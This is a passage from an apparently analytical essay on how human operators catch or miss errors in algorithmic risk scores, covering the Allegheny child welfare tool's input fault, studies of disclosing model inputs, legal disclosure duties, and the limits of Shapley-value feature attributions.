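Experience made no measurable difference to how workers responded to the fault. On referrals without a mandatory flag, a score that was too low raised the chance of investigation by 14 percentage points among senior screeners, 15 among junior screeners and 14 among temporary staff. This is encouraging, but the newer staff worked alongside people who had made these decisions without a score. Staff in an office where nobody had done so might respond differently.

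This may be largely because workers gave the score little weight. During the fault, each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of investigation, after adjusting for the same other factors. At that rate, a score five points too low would reduce a family's chance of investigation by less than 6 percentage points. Relying so little on a score limits the effect of its errors, even when workers don't notice them.

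Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may have reacted less to scores that were too high because they feared missing a child in danger more than opening an unnecessary investigation. Scores that are too high may also be harder to recognise as wrong. A screener who sees six earlier referrals beside a score as low as 4 has an obvious reason to doubt it. Recording a missing input as zero can raise the score if that input has a negative weight, but few screeners would know which facts in a file should have lowered the score.

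The fault could also have led a researcher who looked for racial bias in the logs, using only the displayed scores, to blame workers for a gap that came from the tool's wrong inputs. At the same displayed score, workers investigated referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than referrals about white children. But the fault was more likely to make scores too low for Black children and too high for white children. When Cheng and Chouldechova took this into account, the difference shrank to 0.2 points.

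### The racial gap with and without workers

A different Cheng led *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which compared workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide. In this hypothetical, the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool labelled high risk.

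| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Workers investigated 2,403 fewer Black children than the rule would have, and 407 more white children. These figures count a child once for each referral. The size of the difference depends partly on the cut-off, since 15 produces the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. But the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off in that range.

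Some of the 11-point difference may come from the fault itself rather than from workers correcting the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues applied their rule to the corrected scores, but for much of this period the workers saw the faulty ones. The fault tended to lower Black children's scores, so workers who partly followed the scores they saw would have investigated fewer of these children than the corrected scores implied. A smaller gap also doesn't show that the workers' decisions were better. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, although, judging by the interviews, workers had other aims, such as a child's immediate safety.

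Workers could also have narrowed the racial gap without understanding the inputs. Nine of the 13 workers Cheng and colleagues interviewed in 2021 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. The decisions in the table date from the first version of the tool, which did use benefit records. But according to the county's FAQ, which Cheng and colleagues cite, for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. A worker who marked down the score of every family on food stamps would have adjusted nearly half of them in the wrong direction. Marking down those scores would still have narrowed the racial gap, because Black families in the county had more contact with public services.

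Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared workers' decisions before and after they had the tool, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. The racial gap in investigation rates had been 10.9 percentage points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3. The reduction was concentrated among the highest-risk referrals, which workers had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the tool. Two of the three researchers built the tool, but their result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues'. Workers with the tool produced a smaller gap than either the tool or the workers would have produced alone. Grimon and Mills also found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children.

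### A score that teams could see only in the morning

Workers can also protect families from a bad score by paying little attention to any score. In a large county in the western United States, teams met each morning and afternoon to decide which reports to investigate, but a technical limitation let them see the risk score only in the morning. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference to estimate the score's effect from about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. They report that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals but had no such effect on high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even though teams appeared to consult the score more often.

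This is weak evidence about cause. Morning teams investigated 48% of their cases and afternoon teams 37%, though the average score was 11 for both. The researchers could not check whether this difference existed before the score was introduced, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning and afternoon meetings apart in that period. In the abstract, they describe comparing how the two groups changed over time, but in discussing the study's limitations, they say the timestamps made that design impossible.

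The county's model deliberately leaves out the current referral. A team that investigates a family with a low score may be rightly taking into account what the caller said, but the log will record this the same way as a disagreement over the family's past. The fading effect is just as ambiguous. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have absorbed the tool's predictions or learned to disregard them. They also suggest investigating high-risk referrals by default, with teams giving a reason when they don't. Those reasons would show what the staff believed, if they wrote candidly.

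### When judges override

People's overrides should improve on an algorithm's recommendations if they are generally good at spotting where it has gone wrong. This is hard to check for bail decisions because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a method that allows for these missing outcomes and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random.

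The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to Angelova and colleagues. So human discretion can improve decisions, but a court that gives every judge the same power to override will mostly get worse decisions from it. Comparing decisions with outcomes can't show whether the successful judges had a better idea of which inputs the algorithm used. They may have been better at judging defendants or more selective about when to intervene.

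The fault in Allegheny's system removed facts that workers could look up, so anyone who read the file could make up for it. The judges, by contrast, were overriding an algorithm with no known fault of this kind. To improve on it, they needed relevant information that it lacked or a better way to weigh the information it had. Reconsidering a defendant's old convictions may not give a judge either of these.

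### What a check against the case would miss

Allegheny's records support the view that operators can catch errors without knowing a system's inputs. The screeners in the logs did not know that some inputs had turned into zeros, but they still investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. Most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed also knew little about what went into the score. On this view, an operator needs to know the case, because a score that does not fit it will look wrong to her.

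In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that human oversight does not protect people from the harms of government algorithms, even when the overseers receive explanations. He says policies requiring oversight create a "false sense of security" that lets agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability.

Green's claim is too strong for the Allegheny evidence if it means that oversight never helps, but the worry about false security fits the same records. Workers made up for many of the scores that were too low, one family at a time, while the fault continued for two and a half years. A manager who looked only at their decisions might have concluded that the tool was working. The workers also did little about scores that were too high, which could have led to unwarranted investigations of families. The bail study also supports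 Green, although the 10% of judges who succeeded show that some people can do the job.

Knowing the case is enough to catch a bad score only if operators have a separate and correct source of information about it. In Allegheny, the error arose between the database and the score, so screeners could catch it by checking the database. That check fails if the database itself is out of date. Suppose it still lists a violent former partner as living with a mother and her children, and this raises the family's score from 8 to 14. A screener who opens the file finds the same outdated record that raised the score, so 14 looks about right to her.

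A caseworker can also miss small errors. If her own estimate of the right score is usually accurate only to within four points, a score that is three points off won't stand out. A surprising score isn't good evidence of a fault either. The caseworker in Douglas County who guessed 8 and saw 15 had no reason to think the software had broken down.

A proxy is even harder to catch from a single case. Suppose a model adds two points to the score of every family in a poor neighbourhood, though those families are at no greater risk than similar families elsewhere. Each score looks plausible beside the family's file, particularly to a screener who also associates poverty with neglect. Finding the problem requires comparing many similar families across neighbourhoods, which a screener can't do with only one report in front of her.

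Even when she notices a mismatch, she needs to know the model's inputs to respond correctly. For example, a family might have a score of 6 when a neighbour has just reported a serious injury to a child. Whether she should count the injury in full on top of the score depends on whether the model already takes account of allegations, and she can't find that out by checking the score against the case.

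De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the Allegheny screen had displayed the input values, perhaps by seeing a zero beside "earlier referrals" for a family they knew well. But they also think workers might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, and so missed more of the families whose scores were too low.

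## Telling operators which inputs are used: experiments and rules

A screen showing the value of every input might have exposed Allegheny's zeros, but it would have given screeners a lot to read. The tool uses more than 100 factors for each child, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). *Input disclosure* can be much simpler. It means telling operators, before or during their work, which inputs the system uses or which relevant ones it lacks. One sentence may be enough, and operators don't have to understand how the model turns inputs into a score.

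### One sentence in a forecasting task

The best evidence that disclosing inputs helps operators comes from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, *Management Science*, 2026). In the first online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products. They saw an algorithm's predictions but were not told its inputs. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's, a habit called naïve advice weighting, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

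In the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence naming the input that the algorithm used. Prediction error fell by 25%, although participants still did not know how the algorithm worked. The earlier example of two products suggests why. A forecaster who knows that the algorithm uses only A has a reason to make a large correction for the product whose B is 100 and none for the one whose B is zero.

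A sentence about the algorithm's training data brought no such improvement. This makes it less likely that the other sentence worked merely by prompting people to think harder about the algorithm. The result also fits the difference between training data and inputs, since a forecaster who learns that the algorithm was built from last year's sales still can't tell whether it uses B.

In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop participants from averaging altogether by encouraging them to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information. Error fell by 34%. The approach resembles the adjustment question proposed in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. The 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments, so the extra nine percentage points can't confidently be credited to the new method.

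Error has to fall by roughly 17% to undo a 20% rise, and by roughly 38% to undo a 61% rise. A 25% fall is therefore about enough to undo much of the rise, if the starting points were similar. But the fall doesn't show whether the sentence corrected a false belief or told participants something they had never considered, because either would have improved their forecasts.

### Eight facts about a house

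A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 people in the United States to estimate what houses had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model. The researchers deliberately left three of these facts out of the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's material and finish. The model was about 70% accurate, compared with 81% for a model that used all eight.

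Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, then priced 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the three missing facts would have raised the model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half. Participants therefore couldn't succeed by always adding to the model's price.

A control group received no notice about the missing facts. A second group received one notice at the start that named the missing facts. A third group received the same notice, plus a reminder with every house that highlighted the missing facts in yellow and suggested taking them into account.

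| Notice | How much closer to the true price participants were than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

In every group, participants' estimates were more accurate than the model's. The estimates of those who got constant reminders were about $2,760 closer to the true price than the control group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with reminders having either no benefit or a modest one.

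The reminders did change how people used the information. Holstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct each participant's estimate from the model's prediction and the three missing facts. The mean squared error was almost half as large with constant reminders as without them. The change came from the 172 participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. In the other groups, these people tended to rely on their own reading of all the facts. One of them wrote that the model's predictions hadn't helped at all, "especially since they were missing information". With constant reminders, more of them started from the model's price and corrected it.

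Among the 492 less experienced participants, those who saw constant reminders responded by giving more weight to the rating of material and finish, the most informative of the missing facts. But those who had only the single notice made larger errors than the control group. The increase was small, at 0.035 standard deviations, and only about twice its standard error. The researchers' equation accounted for differences between houses but apparently not for each person supplying 12 estimates, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The harm is plausible, but it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

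### Why one notice helped more than the other

A notice can't add much to what people have already learned, and people in the housing experiment could find out for themselves what the model was missing. They had only eight facts to consider and 12 practice rounds to compare the model's price with the real one. Across all three groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing facts when describing how they made their estimates. One member of the control group had worked out a rule of going above the model's price when the ratings were above 6.

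Few operators have that chance. Allegheny's screeners can consult hundreds of pieces of data, and the outcome their tool predicts may take two years to appear. Holstein and colleagues suspect that notices would help more in such settings, but they haven't tested this.

The size of the right correction was also harder to work out for the houses than in the simple example of A and B. When a model adds up its inputs and leaves out one fact, Z, the correction it needs is

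b × (Z − the value of Z expected from the model's inputs),

where b is the effect of one unit of Z on the outcome. In the shop example, B was unrelated to A and averaged zero. The expected value was therefore zero, and the forecaster was right to add the whole effect of B. Houses are different. Suppose a second bathroom adds $20,000 to a price, and houses of a certain age have 1.6 bathrooms on average. A model that knows the age but not the bathrooms has already allowed for 1.6 of them. For a house with two, the right correction is 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,000. Someone who adds the full $20,000 makes an error of $12,000, which is worse than leaving the model's price alone.

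A notice that the model doesn't use the number of bathrooms is true, but it gives operators neither b nor the expected number. One participant, who had long experience and constant reminders, supplied both from memory. They assumed that the model took "an average stance" on the unknown facts, then adjusted the price up or down from there.

Less experienced participants who saw the notice once gave higher prices overall, by 0.093 standard deviations, but hardly changed the weight they put on the model's prediction. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the single notice may have made these participants distrust the model. The results are at least as consistent with a different mistake. Participants may have raised their prices to account for the missing facts without considering what the model had already assumed about them.

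The theory of Amin and colleagues gives a way to measure how much a missing fact is worth. They define the value of a signal S, written v(S), as the most by which it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss. If the loss is the squared error of a forecast, v(S) is the part of the outcome's variance that S explains. The value of a second signal to someone who already has the first is the value of the pair minus the value of the first:

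v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

In their paper, H is what the person knows and A is what the AI contributes. They prove that a signal's value to someone who already has other information can be any multiple, zero or greater, of its value alone. The same subtraction also works for facts that a person adds to an AI's prediction.

The type of heating, for example, was one of the best single predictors of price in the data. But adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the rating of material and finish, because the model's other inputs already carried most of the same information. Participants who judged heating by how well it predicts prices on its own would have counted much of its effect twice. Participants seem not to have done this, and only 4% mentioned heating in their explanations. But they had little opportunity to, since 10 of the 12 practice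 houses had the same type of heating.

People's existing beliefs may also affect how they respond to transparency. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied reactions to a system that detects emotions. Transparency helped people who had no idea how the system worked, but those who already had a theory tended to fixate on its flaws and lose confidence in it. The finding is about how accurate people thought the system was, not how well they used it. But it suggests that a notice could affect a newcomer who knows nothing about the inputs differently from a supervisor who has held a false belief about them for years.

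### Notices about a proxy

A list of inputs doesn't tell an operator which of them are proxies. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested notices that added this information. They asked 350 members of the public to judge, with help from an AI model, whether borrowers on Prosper, a website for personal loans, would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented the borrowers' genders, assigning them so that women had repaid late more often. One version of the model used gender, and the other used the borrower's university, which was also invented and was sometimes a women's college.

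Each participant judged ten borrowers, read some notices, then judged ten more. In both sets, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The women's rate was therefore about 67% of the men's, and a ratio below 80% is evidence of adverse impact under American discrimination law.

Every participant read a notice saying that the model had failed this 80% test. In the university condition, some also saw a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest read only a general warning about proxies, with postcodes and race in hiring as the example. None of these notices listed the model's inputs. Separately, more than half of the participants saw a feature attribution with every prediction, a bar chart showing how far each input had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late".

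The results for the university model compare the same people before and after the notices.

| Notices | Feature attributions shown? | Saw the model as less fair? | Treated women and men more equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | No | No | No |
| Bias and the colleges' link to gender | No | Yes | No |
| Bias only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and the colleges' link to gender | Yes | Yes | Yes |

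People who learned of the bias and the colleges' link to gender, but saw no attributions, recognised the problem but didn't correct it. Goyal and colleagues think these participants lacked the information to overturn individual predictions. Someone who knows that Bryn Mawr is a women's college still can't tell how much it lowered a particular applicant's chances, or whether she would have failed anyway because of the size of her loan. Some participants also had trouble remembering which colleges were linked to which gender. Others saw the bias and chose "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model.

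The notices look more successful when combined with attributions partly because they were undoing harm. Before any notice, participants who saw attributions treated women less equally than participants who didn't. Participants who had both notices and attributions recognised unfairness better than participants who had neither, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how equally they treated women and men.

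In the version that used gender openly, the bias notice did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was or how equally they treated men and women. People who saw attributions had often already noticed that the model used gender. After the notice, they approved more women but also slightly more men, which made the effect on the ratio less clear.

Practice may account for some of the apparent success, because everyone read the bias notice and no group judged a second set of borrowers without it. Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point when people who saw attributions learned of both the bias and the link. That drop is partly an artefact, because the researchers had made women in the data more likely to repay late, so anyone who corrected for the bias was bound to lose some measured accuracy.

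### What is known about professionals

All three studies used members of the public, and the forecasting and housing experiments do not appear to have been repeated with working professionals in any study published in 2025 or 2026. Recent experiments on disclosure tend to disclose something other than the AI's inputs. For example, in *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 people online to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Some participants saw only an AI's prediction. Others also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, how confident it was in each case, or how accurate it had been for similar individuals.

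Participants who received any of this information about performance did better than those who received none. Information about confidence, or about accuracy for similar people, also helped them judge when to trust the AI. But performance information doesn't tell operators which inputs the AI uses. A loan officer who knows that a model is right only 60% of the time for self-employed applicants has reason to review their applications more carefully, but she still doesn't know whether to adjust the model's prediction for a lost contract.

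The nearest evidence on professionals comes from two studies that weren't designed to test disclosure. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues neglected the overlap even after learning the AI's inputs, and some of Douglas County's caseworkers were wrong about the inputs even after training. Neither study had a comparison group without the information, so disclosure may have helped somewhat in both. The studies do show that professionals can be told the inputs and forget them, or remember them and fail to act on them. Constant reminders might prevent the forgetting, but they are less likely to help a radiologist who knows the inputs and doesn't see what follows from them.

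### Would operators game the score?

Allegheny County told its screeners little about the inputs because it worried that screeners might manipulate them. The worry is reasonable. A screener who is sure a child is in danger and knows which entries raise the score might choose those entries. A loan officer who earns a commission on every approval has a motive to try several figures for an applicant's income.

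How much an operator could manipulate a score depends on which inputs she enters herself. In Allegheny County, the tool generates the score at a click from records the county already holds. The original version drew on 21 sources, including mental health services and the county jail. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services contrasts this with Structured Decision Making, an older kind of tool that depends on information staff type in, and adds that screeners can't alter a score by hand. They do have real influence over it through their choice of whom to name on a report, which determines whose records the tool reads. Since version 2, they also choose which category of allegation to enter. But even a screener who knows that a father's old jail booking counts can't remove it from the database.

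Secrecy also doesn't stop people from experimenting with the tool, as some of Allegheny's workers did. A worker who has to guess the inputs may still try to influence the score, and may move it in the wrong direction. Anyone determined to manipulate the tool could read the county's documentation online, so the workers most likely to stay uninformed were those too busy to look.

An agency can also disclose selectively. Telling screeners that the score does not use what the caller said gives them nothing to manipulate, because the tool has no field for it. It is also the fact they most need in order to make proper use of what only they know. To avoid double counting, they also need to know some of the inputs the tool does use, but not the weights or cut-offs, which would most help someone trying to push a case over a threshold. The agency could also log every change staff make to an entry before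 rerunning the tool. A supervisor could then see that a loan officer had tried four different incomes for one applicant.

These replies are weaker where the operator types in most of the data, and nobody seems to have compared manipulation in offices with and without disclosure. They also don't settle what to tell the public. Privacy International's tests suggested that applicants can rewrite a CV to suit a scoring system, and a recruiter who knows the inputs could coach a favourite. But an employer can tell its recruiters which inputs are used without telling every applicant.

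An accurate notice can be hard to write. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services states publicly that its tool uses earlier reports of maltreatment, whether or not investigators confirmed them. But state law requires the county to delete reports after a time (one year and 120 days for unfounded reports), and the tool can't use deleted reports. A screener who has read the county's statement and remembers an unfounded report from three years ago would be wrong to assume that it raised the score. The tool may also miss records that the county has filed under a duplicate identity for the same person.

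The county says that race is not an input, but that some of the inputs, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with it. This is more careful than a bare list of inputs, and a screener who reads it should realise that the scores carry some information about race. But the loan experiment suggests that she might recognise the problem and still not know what to do about a particular score.

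For people who learned an earlier version, the most useful notice may be a list of changes. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) has such a list, which includes public benefit records among the sources dropped in version 2. Workers who still believed that food stamps raised the score needed that entry, which would have fit on the screen beside the score. According to the same document, the fields taken from a source could change even when the source stayed, so a short list of sources can't correct every outdated belief.

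### What the law requires

Most legal duties to disclose inputs require telling the organisation that buys the system or the person it assesses, but few require telling the person who uses the score.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions for use, with specifications for the input data "when appropriate" | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
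| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The operator | Enough to understand the system's capacities and limitations | Postponed to the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The operator, through training; the person affected, through a notice | Competence to oversee the system; the fact that the organisation uses it | Postponed to the same dates |
| US health IT certification rule | Selected users at hospitals and clinics | "Source attributes", including whether certain personal traits are inputs | Applied from January 2025; the government has proposed removing it |
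| US credit rules | The applicant | The main reasons for a refusal | In force |

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of systems classed as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring, to give buyers instructions for interpreting the output and using it properly. The instructions go to the bank or employer, not directly to the loan officer or recruiter. They must specify the input data only "when appropriate", which is open to interpretation, and a specification of the data's format could satisfy an engineer without telling anyone that the model does not account for a recent job loss.

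Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their relevant capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly and decide not to follow it, but it doesn't mention inputs. A loan officer could fairly argue that a system's lack of employment data is a limitation she needs to know about, but the Article leaves suppliers and buyers to decide how much she must be told. Article 26 requires buyers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires buyers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them. That notice doesn't cover what data the system uses, although Article 86 lets some of those affected ask for an explanation of the main elements of a decision.

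These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The American rule on health software is more specific about inputs. To get federal certification for their products, developers of electronic health records must make plain-language descriptions of their predictive tools available. The descriptions must include the tool's purpose, its known risks, how well it performed in tests, and whether it uses any of certain listed variables, including race, ethnicity, sex and date of birth. This would correct a doctor who wrongly thought that a model used race, but it might not help one who wrongly thought that a sepsis model used only information about the patient's condition, because the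 listed variables don't include orders for antibiotics or blood cultures.

The rule also refers to a limited set of identified users, so a hospital can give access to the committee that chooses its software without showing anything to the doctor who receives the alert. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the source attributes as part of wider deregulation. If the proposal becomes final, hospitals will depend on whatever developers choose to tell them.

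American credit law requires the most concrete information, but for the applicant rather than the operator. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender relied on a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, even when their connection with repayment isn't obvious. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

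A loan officer could learn something about the model from these notices, but she would get a distorted picture because they name only factors that counted heavily against people the bank refused. An input that usually helps applicants might never appear, and information the model doesn't have wouldn't appear either. The officer who approved a loan to the man who had just lost his job would have received no notice, because the law doesn't require reasons for approvals.

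No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules changed operators' beliefs about inputs. The European duties have been postponed to December 2027, so a bank or employer could still measure this by questioning its staff before then and asking the same questions a year later.

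## Feature attribution: what it computes and what people learn from it

A *feature attribution*, like the bar charts that Goyal and colleagues showed to participants, divides one output of a model into contributions from each input. In a chart for a loan applicant, bars point one way for inputs that raised the applicant's score and the other way for inputs that lowered it. A loan officer who is told only that the model uses income doesn't learn how much income affected that score.

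The officer might learn from such a chart which inputs the model uses, get better at predicting its scores, or make better loan decisions, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Popowski and colleagues' participants predicted an algorithm's rankings well despite having wrong ideas about its inputs. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists mostly knew the AI's inputs but still combined its evidence badly with their own. What the officer can learn also depends on what the bars measure.

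### How the credit is divided

The best-known method uses the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from joint work among the contributors. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes the calculation as a move from knowing none of a person's inputs to knowing all of them. The expected score starts at the average. The software then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. An input's effect can depend on which inputs came before it, so the method averages that effect over every possible order.

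Suppose there are n inputs. Let T be any set of them that leaves out input i, and let g(T) be the expected score when only the inputs in T are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T) ],

where the sum runs over every such set T, and |T| is the number of inputs in it. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when input i joins those in T. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. With three inputs there are six orders, and any given input comes first in two of them, so its effect on the plain average gets a weight of one third.

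An applicant's Shapley values always add up to the difference between her score and the average score. If the average is 60 and she scores 72, her values add up to 12.

Even a correct chart can mislead someone who forgets that it measures differences from the average. Suppose each earlier referral adds one point to a family's risk score, and the average family has three. In a model that adds up points, the usual Shapley calculation multiplies each input's weight by the input's difference from its average, so a family with two referrals gets −1 for that input. A screener who sees the bar pointing down beside "earlier referrals" might wrongly conclude that referrals lower the score.

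A family with exactly three referrals, the average number, gets no bar for referrals, even though the model uses that input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends this result because an input at its average value does nothing to make the output unusual. The missing bar is a good answer if a screener asks why this family's score is higher than most, but a bad one if she asks whether the model uses referrals.

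### An unused input that gets credit

Until the software has revealed every input, it has to fill in values for the rest. The *conditional* version of the Shapley value averages over people who share the inputs revealed so far. The *interventional* version draws the missing values from the whole population, even if they don't fit the revealed ones.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* shows what this choice can do, using a model that has two inputs and ignores one of them:

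f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

Suppose x₁ is 1 if an applicant has a job and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if she has a payslip and 0 if not. Everyone with a job has a payslip and nobody else does, so the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average output is 0.5. An applicant with both gets an output of 1, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide between the two inputs.

In the conditional version, revealing the job first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the payslip then adds nothing. Because everyone with a payslip has a job, revealing the payslip first also raises the expected output to 1, and the job then adds nothing. In the interventional version, revealing the payslip first leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the software still draws the job from the whole population. The job then adds 0.5.

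| Revealed first | Job (conditional) | Payslip (conditional) | Job (interventional) | Payslip (interventional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payslip | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

A loan officer who sees two equal bars in the conditional chart could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model uses payslips. She might then spend time correcting a payslip record that cannot affect the score.

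She may also be unable to tell which version she is looking at. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution tool, in 2017, they defined its values in the conditional way but approximated them with the interventional calculation, because conditional values are hard to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that the interventional calculation is the right method in the first place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier catalogue of at least four different "Shapley values" used to explain models.

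The interventional version fits the definition of a used input better. If changing an input alone can never change the output, that input gets exactly zero, so any bar in an exact interventional chart is proof that the model uses the input. But like a counterfactual test, it may run the model on people who don't exist, such as an applicant with a job and no payslip. Suppose the bank replaces its model with

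f(x₁, x₂) = 11x₁ − 10x₂.

No real applicant's output changes, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, but the interventional values for an applicant with a job become 5.5 for the job and −5 for the payslip. The officer would think a payslip counts heavily against people, although having one has never lowered a real applicant's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because of implausibly large values like these.

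Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the interventional and conditional versions a catch-22, since the conditional version also needs a model of how the inputs are related, which may be wrong. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) replies that each version is meaningful when used for the right question. An officer who wants to know whether correcting a record could change the score needs the interventional version. An auditor who suspects that scores carry information about race might prefer the conditional one because it can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. This defence of the mathematics is convincing, but it helps an operator only if someone labels the chart with the question it answers.

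### Missing bars and conflicting charts

An input can also affect an applicant's score without appearing in the chart. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the contributions that go into a Shapley value can cancel out, so a value of zero doesn't show that the input contributed nothing. Suppose a lender's model gives these scores, and a quarter of applicants fall into each group.

| | No existing loan | Existing loan |
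|---|---|---|
| Out of work | 40 | 70 |
| Employed | 80 | 70 |

An existing loan raises the scores of applicants who are out of work, perhaps because another lender has already checked them, and lowers the scores of employed applicants by adding to their debts. The average score is 65. For an employed applicant with a loan, revealing the loan first raises the expected score from 65 to 70, while revealing it after her employment lowers the expected score from 75 to 70. These effects average to zero, so the chart shows no bar for the loan, even though she would have scored 80 instead of 70 without it. Because the two inputs are unrelated here, the conditional and interventional versions give the same result, and switching between them wouldn't help.

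Different methods can disagree about the same applicant without any of them being wrong. The Shapley value of her loan is 0, but rerunning the model without the loan gives an effect of −10, and comparing people who have loans with the average gives +5. An officer who changed software could see the loan's bar appear, disappear or switch direction even though the model was the same.

Charts that summarise a whole model lose more information. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) explains that many common tools produce them by ignoring the sign of each attribution and averaging the sizes over the training cases. In the example, employment gets 10 points and the existing loan gets 5. The officer would learn that the model uses the loan, a fact her applicant's own chart had hidden, but not that a loan helps some applicants and hurts others.

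All of this assumes that the chart was not designed to mislead. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites research showing that designers can deliberately build misleading explanations, including ones that leave out an input the model uses.

### Limits that better software can't remove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable. Its theorems cover every method that is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference such as its average output, and *linear*, meaning that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. If the model is flexible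 enough, as neural networks easily are, a user relying on such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

Two models can give an input the same attribution even if they respond differently when that input changes. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the average score is 50, and an applicant who earns $60,000 scores 70. The attributions must add up to the 20-point difference, so income, the only input, gets all 20. This is true whether the score rises steadily with income or peaks at $55,000 and is already falling at $60,000. An officer who sees this attribution and tells the applicant that a small pay rise would improve her score is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

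These theorems show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They also don't apply to linear models, where an extra dollar of income has the same effect at every income. They are therefore less of a concern for an operator who uses a simple scorecard than for one who uses a neural network.

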